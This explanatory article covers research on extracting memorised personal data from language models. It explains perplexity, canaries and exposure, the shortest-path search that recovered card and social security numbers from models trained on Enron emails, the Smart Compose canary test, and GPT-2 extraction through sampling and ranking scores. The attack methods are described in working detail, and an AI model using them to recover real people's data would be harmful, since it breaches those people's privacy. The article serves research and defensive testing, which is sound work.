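# Extracting personal data that language models have memorised from their training text

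## What does it mean for a language model to reveal its training data?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely a piece of text is and uses those estimates to write new text. Developers train it by running it over a large collection of text, which may include web pages, books, computer code or private emails, and gradually adjusting it to predict that text better. The model mostly learns general things, such as spelling, grammar and facts that thousands of pages repeat. But it sometimes stores an exact passage, which a person can recover with the right prompt or search. This becomes a privacy problem when the passage contains personal data, meaning information tied to an identifiable person, such as a name, phone number or card number.

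Two papers established that language models can reveal personal data from their training text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained small models on the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, then recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number by searching through the probabilities that the models assigned to possible numbers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020, formally published in 2021) extracted names, phone numbers, and email and postal addresses from GPT-2, a much larger model that OpenAI had trained on web pages.

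Neither team got a card number by asking a commercial chatbot for one. The card numbers came from models that the researchers had trained themselves, each on a single employee's email. The breakdown of what came out of GPT-2 has a category for contact details but none for card numbers. In the 2019 paper, the researchers did test one commercial product, Google's email-completion tool Smart Compose, but only with random phrases they had planted in its training data, and they could not extract those.

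Nicholas Carlini was first author on both papers. On the 2019 paper he was affiliated with both Google Brain and UC Berkeley, and his co-authors were Chang Liu and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Úlfar Erlingsson of Google Brain and Jernej Kos of the National University of Singapore. The second paper had twelve authors, from Google, Stanford, Berkeley, Northeastern, OpenAI, Harvard and Apple. According to its closing list of contributions, Song and five others proposed the research question and framed the threat model (what an attacker can see and wants). Song was also one of eleven people who wrote and edited the paper, and Song, Erlingsson and Alina Oprea advised on its security goals. Others wrote the code, stated the definitions of memorisation and checked the output by hand.

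### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines as short chunks of text that can be a character, a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "Mary had a little", the phrase needs a noun, so the model should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a much more common word.

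The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\Pr(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The text as a whole then has probability 1/64, or about 0.016. Long texts get minute probabilities simply for being long, so researchers usually average over the tokens. The standard average is perplexity:

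$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

For the example this comes to the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been picking among four equally likely tokens at each step. Had it given each token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would have been about 1.1, close to the minimum of 1. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text likely. (The 2019 paper uses a slightly different quantity, log-perplexity, which adds up the surprise in bits and does not divide by length. The same three tokens score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Low still means likely.)

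To write text, a model also needs a rule for choosing a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeating the prompt may give a different output. A common compromise is to sample from only the few most likely tokens; the GPT-2 attack used the top 40.

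Neither rule is sure to find the most likely sequence as a whole, so a model can store a secret that does not turn up in its ordinary output. In the 2019 paper, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on text to which they had added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". After "is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, so greedy decoding went wrong at the first step. Yet the planted number had the lowest perplexity of the billion nine-digit numbers that could have ended the sentence.

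Language models memorise text because training minimises a loss that is lowest when the model knows the training text by heart. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text, so it reaches zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token that actually came next. Carlini and colleagues therefore describe memorising as the "optimal" solution to the training task.

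Real models stay far from that optimum. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over 40 gigabytes of text, and its loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on text it had never processed. This gap is an average, so a model can predict nearly all of its training text no better than new text and still have memorised some passages word for word. Many researchers nevertheless took small gaps like this as a sign that large models hardly memorise.

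### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Suppose a village choir's web page says "To join, ring Maren Holt on 555-0142", and the page ends up in a model's training data. A model that had never processed the page should give each of the 10,000 possible four-digit endings a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, because it would have no information favouring any of them. If the trained model, given the line up to "555-", assigns the ending 0142 a probability of 0.3, it has memorised the number. It stores information about that specific passage, and so gives the passage an unusually high probability. Predicting the 555 is not evidence of memorisation, since a model could guess it from other phone numbers.

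"Unusually" is the most important word in that definition, because a low perplexity is not evidence of memorisation by itself. The 2019 paper points out that any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Carlini (2020) notes in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* that if a model instead continues "Mary had a little" with "wombat", it probably learned to do so from a particular document.

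Much memorisation is also useful to users. For example, GPT-2 completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city, without harming anyone's privacy. Researchers worry about models memorising details that don't improve their general ability, especially details that appear in only a few documents. However, they have not agreed on a single definition of memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Song co-wrote, lists definitions that range from word-for-word reproduction, through near copies, to the difference that including a passage in training makes to the model's predictions.

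Extraction is the step of getting the number out of the model. An attacker might type the first part of the line, the prefix, and let the model supply the rest, the suffix. Or the attacker might compute the probability of all 10,000 endings and pick the most probable one. The number must come from the model rather than the prompt, because almost any model will output 555-0142 when told to repeat "555-0142", and that reveals nothing about its training data.

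In membership inference, the attacker already has the full line and wants to know only whether the choir's page was in the training data. The answer hardly matters for a choir, but it can matter a great deal for others. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. Membership inference is also part of extraction, because an attacker who makes a model produce a lot of text needs some way to tell which of it is real training text.

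### Why public data can still do harm

The choir put the phone number on the open web, and the rest of GPT-2's training data was also public, so it is reasonable to ask whether the model can leak anything by repeating it.

The usual answer draws on a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that each setting in which people share information has norms about what is appropriate to gather there and where it may go next. On this view, a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks those norms, even if the information wasn't secret. Brown and colleagues list five features that set the expectation: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Maren Holt's number was meant for people who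 wanted to sing. If a chatbot gives it to a stranger who asked about something else, the recipient and the terms have both changed, even though the number was already public.

In a similar real case, GPT-2 output the name, address, email and phone number of a person who had posted them as contact details for a software project. Carlini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 could reproduce passages that had since disappeared from the web pages they came from, so a model can retain text after someone has taken it down. A model can also expose people who didn't write any of the text it was trained on. Brown and colleagues mention an Enron employee who emailed his wife's social security number to set up insurance. She did not work there, and her number ended up in the data through no choice of her own.

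Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train models only on text that people explicitly meant for full public use. They establish that public data can cause harm, but not how much harm it causes. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think it causes little, at least through word-for-word recall of text from a model's first, general round of training. They count 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025, find that nearly half deal with leaks of training data, and call this a misallocation of effort. In their view, the larger dangers include chatbots that look people up on the live web and models that infer private facts from harmless ones. They accept that memorisation is a real risk in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, which often includes users' own data.

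Their distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the ranking. If a chatbot finds Maren Holt's number by opening the choir's page, it is acting as a search engine and reveals nothing about its training data. The number counts as extracted only if the model produces it from its own parameters.

### What the attacker can see, and whom the attacker is after

How much anyone can extract depends on their access to the model. A person using a chat window usually sees only the model's reply. Some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to that text. Anyone who downloads a model has its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can compute every probability, study the model's internal workings or train it further.

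In the choir example, seeing the model's probabilities helps an attacker most when the number's true ending is unlikely to appear in the outputs. If the model gives that ending a probability of 0.3, the outputs alone are enough, because ten samples will include it at least once about 97% of the time. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times chance, an attacker who sees probabilities can rank all 10,000 endings and may well find the true one at the top. An attacker who sees only outputs would need about a thousand samples, on average, to see it once, and would have no way to tell it from hundreds of equally plausible wrong endings.

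Both founding papers assume the middle level of access, in which the attacker can obtain probabilities but cannot inspect the weights. Both call this "black-box" access, which can mislead because it is considerably more access than a chat window gives. NIST reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, so someone who has downloaded the weights but lacks the data falls between the two categories.

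Training data can also leak without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

Attacks also differ in their aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for a particular secret. For example, they know that Maren Holt exists and what a phone number looks like, and they want hers. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker generates a lot of text and keeps whatever seems memorised, no matter whose it is. The GPT-2 team deliberately chose an indiscriminate attack because they wanted to study memorisation in general without giving anyone a tool for use against specific people. The number of passages they found is therefore a poor guide to the chance that an attacker could extract a chosen person's data. The 2019 work on the Enron emails was much closer to a targeted attack,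 since its search started from the known format of a card number or social security number and looked for the digits that filled it.

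## How were card numbers recovered from a model trained on emails?

Before looking for real card numbers, Carlini and colleagues tested whether a small model would memorise a number they had planted in its training data. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 MB of financial news from the Penn Treebank, a standard research dataset. They then used this text to train a character-level model with about 600,000 parameters, which predicted one character at a time. They stopped training when the model performed best on held-back text, so overlong training cannot explain any memorisation they found.

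Given the prompt "My social security number is 078-", the model supplied the rest of the number, even with greedy decoding. In a repeat of the experiment, the model again supplied the remaining five to seven digits from the first two to four.

The test put nobody's privacy at risk, because the number is well known and no longer valid. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, a wallet manufacturer printed it on sample cards in 1938, using the real number of an executive's secretary. Over 40,000 people later reported it as their own, and the agency voided it. A well-known number is not ideal for a memorisation test, since it might already be in the training text. That is unlikely in 5 MB of financial news, but a randomly chosen number would remove the doubt.

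In the slides for their conference talk, Carlini and colleagues used a different number, 281-26-5017, and prompted the model with only "Nicholas's Social Security Number is". The slides show a series of completions, apparently from successive stages of training. The early ones are "disappointed in an" and "20th in the state". A later one, "2812hroke a year", has the first four digits right, and the last is the whole number.

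### Canaries, rank and exposure

These completions prove that a model can store a number, but they give no measure of how strongly it has done so. They also leave open whether a model that fails to complete a number has stored nothing. To measure memorisation, the researchers used canaries. A canary is a random secret that someone deliberately plants in training data to test whether the model memorises it. (The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas.)

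To make a test sentence, a researcher chooses a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks, fills the blanks with random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. Because the digits are random, nothing else in the data could help the model guess them. The other 999,999,999 possible numbers serve as a comparison group.

After training, the researcher computes the log-perplexity of the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The canary's rank is the number of candidates that the model finds at least as likely as the canary, counting the canary itself. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all candidates, $r$ the planted one and $\mathrm{Px}$ the log-perplexity, then

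$$\mathrm{rank}(r) = \left|\{r' \in \mathcal{R} : \mathrm{Px}(r') \le \mathrm{Px}(r)\}\right|$$

Exposure turns the rank into a score in bits:

$$\mathrm{exposure}(r) = \log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(r)$$

The formula compares two counts of guesses. Without the model, a person needs about $|\mathcal{R}|/2$ guesses on average to find the number. With the model, they can try the candidates from most to least likely and find it after exactly $\mathrm{rank}(r)$ guesses. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first count to the second is $\log_2|\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \mathrm{rank}(r) - 1$, and Carlini and colleagues dropped the 1 to simplify later calculations. Each additional bit of exposure therefore halves the number of guesses needed.

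For a nine-digit number, with $10^9$ candidates, the scale looks like this:

| Rank of the canary | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

The canary 281265017 ranked first among the billion candidates, so its exposure was 29.9. The next two, 281265117 and 281265011, each differ from it by one digit.

A model that has memorised nothing puts the canary at a random place in the list. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculated that the median canary would then have an exposure of 1, the average would be about 1.44, and a quarter of canaries would score 2 or more. A single canary with an exposure of 2 is therefore no evidence of memorisation.

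Jagielski also explains exposure in terms of membership inference. Suppose the median canary in a test has an exposure of 10. An attacker could guess that a text of the same format was in the training data whenever the model assigns it a higher probability than that canary. This rule would catch half of the canaries and wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 texts that were not in the data.

Exposure scores are easy to misread when secrets differ in length, because longer secrets have a higher maximum score. The maximum is 13.3 bits for the last four digits of Maren Holt's phone number, 29.9 for a nine-digit social security number and 53.2 for a 16-digit number. At an exposure of 13, Holt's four digits would be at or near the top of their list, whereas the social security number would still have about 120,000 candidates ahead of it.

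Exposure measures a secret's place in a list of candidates, not the chance that the model will output it. The canary 281265017 had the highest possible exposure, yet greedy decoding missed it. In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks* (Carlini, 2019), the model supplied the last five digits once the prompt included "2812". The log-perplexity of the full sentence was 14.63 bits, so the nine digits had a probability of at least 1 in 25,000. That is far higher than one in a billion, but someone sampling from the model might still wait a long time to see them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, therefore reports exposure and recovery separately.

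### How to estimate exposure without scoring every candidate

According to Carlini, scoring every nine-digit number takes a few hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Scoring every 16-digit number would take thousands of GPU-years, so researchers need a way to estimate exposure from a small fraction of the possible numbers.

The simpler method estimates exposure from a random sample of candidates. The canary's rank divided by the number of candidates is the fraction of candidates that are at least as likely as the canary under the model, and exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. If 8 of 1,000 randomly sampled candidates are at least as likely as the canary, the fraction is about 0.008 and the exposure is about 7 bits.

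Sampling works badly for the canaries that matter most. If a canary ranks first out of a billion, a sample of a million other numbers will contain none that ranks higher. The researcher learns only that the exposure is probably above 18 or so, and can't tell whether the canary ranks first or 500th.

The other method fits a curve to the candidates' log-perplexities. When Carlini and colleagues plotted these for all the candidates, the histogram closely matched a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. A researcher can therefore score a modest sample, fit such a curve and measure the area to the left of the canary's log-perplexity. That area estimates the fraction of candidates more likely than the canary, and its negative logarithm estimates the exposure.

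This estimate can exceed the true maximum. The count always includes the canary itself, so the true fraction for a nine-digit number is never below one in a billion, but a smooth curve has no such limit. If the canary lies so far to the left that the remaining area is 1 in $2^{35}$, the estimate is 35 bits, although the true maximum is 29.9. The recurrent networks that the team compared on the news text scored between 35 and 38 on a canary with a maximum of about 30. The excess is useful because it distinguishes a canary that only just ranked first from one far ahead of the rest.

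However, the method relies on the curve being accurate in its extreme tail, where the sample contains few candidates or none. The researchers tested the fit on a million candidates and found no significant mismatch, but this kind of test mostly checks the middle of the distribution. An estimate a few bits from the maximum could easily be on the wrong side of it.

### Searching for the most likely number

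An attacker who does not know the secret cannot compute its exposure. They can instead search for the number to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may be the memorised one. Carlini and colleagues estimated that trying all $10^{16}$ possible card numbers would take 4,100 GPU-years, so they adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

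The search treats the possible numbers as a tree. The tree starts from an empty sequence, branches to each possible first digit, and branches again from each of those to each possible second digit, and so on. Each branch has a weight, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that digit, so more likely digits have lower weights. The weights along a path add up to the log-perplexity of the number at its end, so the path with the lowest total weight leads to the most likely number.

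Suppose a model is generating a two-digit number, and it gives 0 a probability of 0.6 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.4. The most likely second digit is 5 after 0, with a probability of 0.2, and 8 after 2, with a probability of 0.9.

Greedy decoding picks 0 over 2 as the first digit, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then picks 5. The result, 05, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. But 28 has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, three times as high. Greedy decoding misses 28 because it can't change the first digit after picking it.

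The shortest-path search avoids the mistake by keeping a queue of unfinished numbers and always extending the cheapest:

1. The queue holds only the empty string, at a cost of 0. The search removes it and adds "0", which costs 0.74 bits, and "2", which costs 1.32.
2. The cheapest entry is "0". The search removes it and adds its extensions. The best of them, "05", costs 0.74 + 2.32 = 3.06.
3. The cheapest entry is now "2", at 1.32. The search removes it and adds its extensions. The best of them, "28", costs 1.32 + 0.15 = 1.47.
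4. The cheapest entry is "28". It is complete, so the search stops and returns it.

The search can safely stop there because everything left in the queue already totals more than 1.47 bits, and no digit can lower that total.

In such a small tree, the search has to open both branches and saves very little work. With longer numbers it saves a great deal, because most prefixes never reach the front of the queue. A nine-digit search rules out a million numbers for each three-digit prefix it doesn't extend.

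The researchers made the search 50 to 500 times faster by removing many entries from the queue in each round, because a GPU can score thousands of prefixes in the time it takes to score one. The first complete number they found was no longer certain to be the most likely, so they continued for as many rounds as they had already run and kept the most likely number from the whole search.

The search took about $10^5$ queries instead of $10^9$ on a model that had fully memorised a nine-digit canary. It took about $10^4$ for the most strongly memorised canaries. Carlini reports that extracting even 16-digit card numbers and eight-character passwords took only tens of thousands of queries.

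These figures apply only to secrets that the model has memorised, because the search is quick only when one number stands out as more likely than the rest. If the model gave every number the same probability, all prefixes of a given length would be equally likely, and the search would have to explore nearly all of them. The method doesn't help an attacker find a number that the model never stored.

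Carlini and colleagues also used the search to check that exposure measures something real. They trained many models on the news text with canaries drawn from about $2^{30}$ possibilities, varied the training settings and the number of copies, and tried to extract the canary from each model. Extraction always worked when the exposure was above 33 and never worked when it was below 31. The switch comes where the theory puts it, since a canary with about $2^{30}$ rivals reaches the top of the list at an exposure of 30. (Values above 30 can only be estimates from the fitted curve, which may be why the switch comes slightly late.)

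### Ten secrets in the Enron emails

These results could have been an artefact of planting odd sentences in a corpus of news. The team therefore turned to the Enron emails, several hundred thousand messages that a US energy regulator published while investigating the company. These emails contained secrets that no researcher had planted.

Consultants from the software company Nuix found 60 items with credit card numbers in one version of the email collection, and 572 with social security or other national identity numbers, according to the electronic-discovery group EDRM (2013). Some of the 60 were departmental contact lists with hundreds of card numbers each.

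Carlini and colleagues used much less than that. They kept only the body of each email, without attachments or the quoted text of the message it answered. They also removed automatic emails and those sent to the whole company. Then they sorted the rest by sender and trained a separate character-level model for each employee who had sent at least one secret. Each model's training data was 1.7 to 5.6 MB of one person's writing, roughly the size of the news collection. They used the same kind of network as before, but with 1,024 units per layer instead of 200.

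The table shows the ten secrets tested. The fourth column converts each secret's exposure into its place in the list of possible numbers, assuming that a social security number has nine free digits and a card number has 16.

| Sender | Secret | Exposure in bits | Approximate place in the list | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card number | 52 | 2 | Yes |
| B | Social security number | 13 | 120,000 | No |
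| B | Social security number | 16 | 15,000 | No |
| C | Social security number | 10 | 980,000 | No |
| C | Social security number | 22 | 240 | No |
| D | Social security number | 32 | 1 (estimate above the maximum) | Yes |
| F | Social security number | 13 | 120,000 | No |
| F | Card number | 36 | 150,000 | No |
| G | Card number | 29 | 19 million | No |
| G | Card number | 48 | 36 | Yes |

The search recovered three of the ten, two card numbers and one social security number. The other seven also scored far above the 1 or 2 bits expected by chance, and the researchers describe all ten as heavily memorised. Sender C's second social security number ranked roughly 240th out of a billion possibilities. Anyone who could check guesses, for example on a website that accepts or rejects the number, could find it by trying the candidates in order.

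A model could predict some digits of a card number without having memorised it, because the first six (eight on some newer cards) identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Predicting a six-digit issuer code and the check digit would narrow the search by only seven digits, or about 23 bits. All four card numbers had higher exposures than that, and the two that the search recovered exceeded it by at least 25 bits. A gap that large has to come from the specific numbers in the emails.

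Sender G's second card is harder to explain. A 16-digit number has a maximum exposure of 53.2 bits, and the canary experiments suggest that extraction should fail below roughly that level. Yet the search recovered this number at 48 bits, so the threshold did not hold exactly for real secrets, and the paper does not explain why. The fitted curve may have been off by five bits, since the exposures are evidently estimates (sender D's 32 is above the maximum for nine digits). Or the number may really have ranked about 36th, and the search may have returned a list from which the researchers, who knew the answer, could pick it out. An attacker might manage the same, since only one in ten random 16-digit strings has a valid check digit, which would leave three or four candidates. The card may also have had 15 digits, as American Express cards do, which would lower the maximum to 49.8 bits.

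The paper is also inconsistent about how long the attack took. The researchers give the time for the three extractions as under an hour in the table's caption, but as "a few hours" in the text. They warn that a real attack would be slower, because they ran theirs on their own machines instead of querying a remote service.

Three out of ten is also not the rate at which models leak secrets, because Carlini and colleagues trained models only for people whose emails they knew to contain secrets. Each model learned from one person's emails, so any one secret was a fairly large part of its data. They concede that their search is poorly suited to attacking real products, many of which return only the most likely output. The search also assumes that the attacker knows the words around the secret. The experiment does show that a model can memorise card numbers from ordinary correspondence well enough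 for someone who has never read the emails to recover them from it.

### The test on Gmail's Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues meant exposure mainly as a tool for developers, who can plant canaries before training and measure their exposure afterwards. In one test, they planted a canary of eight random words five times in Wikipedia text and trained models on it with different settings. Some of the models predicted text about equally well but differed widely in how strongly they had memorised the canary. A developer can use this measurement to choose the more private model with little loss of quality.

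Their largest test was on Smart Compose, which could leak private information because it learns from some people's emails and makes suggestions to others. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), written by the team that built the system, describes a dataset of about 8 billion English messages and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words.

Because this model predicts whole words, the canaries were phrases of seven or five random words. The test treated the first two and last two words as known, which left three words to guess in the longer phrases and one in the shorter. Carlini and colleagues inserted different canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences.

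Canaries that occurred only once in the billion showed no sign of memorisation. Exposure rose with more copies, but reached only about 10 even at 10,000 copies. The researchers take this to mean that the model was 1,000 times more likely to produce the canary than another random phrase. Strictly, an exposure of 10 means that the canary ranked in the top thousandth of the list, which doesn't show how much more likely it was than other phrases.

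How far an exposure of 10 is from extraction depends on the number of missing words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, three missing words allow 125 trillion phrases, and about 120 billion of them would rank ahead of the canary at that exposure. Carlini and colleagues are clearly right that their search could not come close to finding it. With one missing word there are only 50,000 candidates, and the same exposure would put the canary in about 49th place. That is much more worrying, although one unknown word in an otherwise known phrase is also a much smaller secret.

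The result is good evidence that Smart Compose was not storing rare phrases from individual emails, but it has little bearing on card numbers. Before training, Chen and colleagues replaced rare words, personal names, email addresses and phone numbers with special tokens. Because the model could choose only from the 50,000 most common words, it would have had great difficulty producing a 16-digit number, whatever the emails contained. The Enron models did not have this limitation, because they generated text one character at a time and learned from unfiltered message text.

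Google used the test as a routine check. Chen and colleagues report that they tested their model extensively, building on the canary work, to make sure it memorised only common phrases that several users had written. If a test finds exposure, Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how often unique sequences occur in the data, or adding differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change the result of training.

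The design of the canaries partly determines how much a low exposure should reassure a developer. In 2019 the researchers wrote that the exact format made little difference, although in their appendix a canary with hyphens between its digits had an exposure of 11.1 after ten passes through the data, compared with 6.1 for an unbroken string. Schwarzschild and colleagues have since found much larger effects when fine-tuning newer models on texts with four-digit codes as canaries.

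Memorisation depended most on whether the model could read the code in its input during training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to sort bank customers' queries and repeat a reference code in its answer. When the query contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 appearances of each canary, the median exposure was below 1.2 when the researchers hid the code during testing. When they also removed the code from the training queries, so that the model had to supply it from memory, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances. By the same logic, an email model would be less likely to memorise an order number that a reply copies from the previous message than one that the writer states for the first time.

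A canary's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared. With GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries in the run appeared four times, and 13.3 when some of the others appeared more often. The Smart Compose test also mixed rare and frequent canaries. If the same effect occurred there, it would have raised the rare canaries' measured exposure, which was negligible anyway.

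Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training, which is harder to allow for. In a small model that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained to rewrite emails, moving a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.3 to 6.8. With GPT-OSS-20B, the late canaries again scored highest when the size of the training updates stayed constant. When the updates shrank towards the end of training, as they do in many real training runs, the order reversed, with late canaries scoring 1.3 and early ones 8.8. A developer who plants canaries at a single point in training could therefore get a low reading from a model that has memorised similar secrets elsewhere in its data.

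## How was personal data recovered from GPT-2 without knowing what to look for?

To search the Enron models, an attacker had to know the format of the secret and the words around it. Carlini and colleagues had planted no secrets in GPT-2 and had no format to search for. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021), by Wallace, Tramèr and two other members of the team, explains that the model might have memorised card numbers, passages from books or pieces of code, and that nobody knew which.

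The researchers first had GPT-2 generate a very large amount of text, hoping that some of it would be copied from the training data. They then ranked the samples by how likely each was to have been memorised, and checked some of those near the top.

The researchers chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons. OpenAI had published the model and trained it on public web pages, so anything the researchers extracted was already public. Carlini notes that an extraction attack could do the most harm when a public model was trained on private data, and that the team avoided such a model for this reason. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, which made the test fairer because the team could not design the attack around text they had already read.

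The researchers masked personal details in the paper, told OpenAI what they had found, and got permission from the person whose details they used as their main example. They published code for the attack and conceded that masking gives only partial protection, since others can run the attack themselves.

### Three ways of generating text

The team used the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to produce three sets of 200,000 samples. Each sample was 256 tokens long, or roughly 200 words.

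For the first set of samples, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing only the special token that marks the start of a text, and sampled each next token from the 40 most likely. The samples had little variety, because this method produces only text to which the model assigns a high probability from the first word. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video-streaming site.

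For the second set, they made the opening of each sample more random by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the temperature $t$ divides every score before the model converts them to probabilities:

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/t)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one brings them closer together. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 10 changes these to about 0.55 and 0.45.

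A high temperature gives varied openings, but keeping it high would also make the model stray from any memorised passage. In the two-token example, the chance of drawing the likelier token 20 times in a row is 12% at a temperature of 1 and about 1 in 130,000 at a temperature of 10. Carlini and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens. Each sample began almost at random, and the model could then follow a memorised passage if the opening led into one.

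For the third set, they prompted the model with snippets of 5 to 10 tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These gave the model realistic openings that it would rarely have produced by itself. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, so the team used a different source to reduce the chance of prompting the model with its own training text. They could not rule out overlap, but argued that it would be rare and only a few tokens long.

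### Why low perplexity is a poor guide

Most of the 600,000 samples were new text, so the researchers needed a way to pick out the copies. They tried taking the samples with the lowest perplexity. In the first set, these included the full MIT licence, a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times in the training data, and the Twitter handles and email addresses of some well-known people. All the memorised text they found this way had probably appeared many times in training.

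Much of the rest was not memorised. A sample that keeps repeating "I love you" has a very low perplexity because the next word is obvious after a few repetitions. Other samples, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, were predictable because any decent language model can produce them, so they reveal nothing about a particular document.

The solution was to compare GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text is. If a sample is predictable by both measures, it is probably repetitive or common. If it is predictable only for GPT-2, the model has probably memorised it. The team used six scores, the first and last of which involve no comparison:

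- Perplexity: the perplexity of the whole sample under the largest GPT-2.
- Small: the logarithm of the sample's perplexity under the smallest GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, divided by the same quantity for the largest.
- Medium: the same ratio, but using a version with about 340 million parameters instead of the smallest.
- zlib: the sample's size after compression with zlib, a common compression program, divided by the logarithm of its perplexity.
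- Lowercase: the sample's perplexity after changing all capitals to small letters, divided by its original perplexity.
- Window: the lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens, which can reveal a memorised passage in the middle of new text.

For the four ratios, written this way round, a high value is suspicious.

An invented example shows how the zlib score works. Suppose GPT-2 produces two samples of 256 tokens, both with a perplexity of 1.5. One repeats "I love you", and the other is the choir's web page with Maren Holt's phone number. Perplexity cannot separate them. In bits, the model's total surprise is the same for both:

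$$256 \times \log_2 1.5 \approx 150$$

Compression does separate them. Zlib shortens text mainly by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so it might reduce the first sample to 240 bits but the choir's page only to 4,000. The compressed size is then 1.6 times GPT-2's surprise for the repeated phrase and 27 times for the choir's page. Ordinary new text of the same length might also compress to 4,000 bits, but with a perplexity of 10 it would carry about 850 bits of surprise, for a ratio of 4.7. The choir's page would therefore rank first and the repeated phrase last. (The actual score uses the average surprise per token rather than the total, but this gives the same order when all samples have the same length.)

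However, zlib has no information about English or about what is common on the web. It compresses a software licence only slightly better than the choir's page, so the licence would also get a high score. A smaller language model can filter out the licence because it has also learned to predict text that occurs thousands of times. It has less capacity to store rare passages, so its perplexity on the choir's page should be much higher than the large model's. If the smaller model's perplexity were 20 and the large model's were 1.5, the ratio of their logarithms would be 7.4. For a text that both models predict equally well, the ratio would be 1.

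The smaller versions of GPT-2 are convenient for this comparison but not ideal, because OpenAI trained them on the same data. They may have memorised some of the same passages, which the comparison would then miss. Carlini and colleagues suggest that using a model trained on entirely separate text would avoid this.

### How many samples were really memorised?

Three sets of samples and six scores gave 18 combinations. For each combination, the researchers selected 100 of the 1,000 highest-ranked samples to check, half of them from the top 250. To avoid near-duplicates, they skipped any sample that shared at least half of its three-word sequences with one already chosen.

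For each of the 1,800 samples, one of four authors then searched the web and counted the sample as memorised if a non-trivial part of it appeared word for word on a page that Google found. The developers of GPT-2 also searched for the samples in the original training data. They counted a passage as a match if all its three-word sequences occurred close together, which could let some false matches through. But the web search required an exact match, so few of the samples that passed both checks are likely to be coincidences.

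The table gives the number memorised out of each 100, with the scores that did best on web snippets first.

| Score | Empty prompt | Decaying temperature | Web snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Distinct samples | 191 | 140 | 273 |

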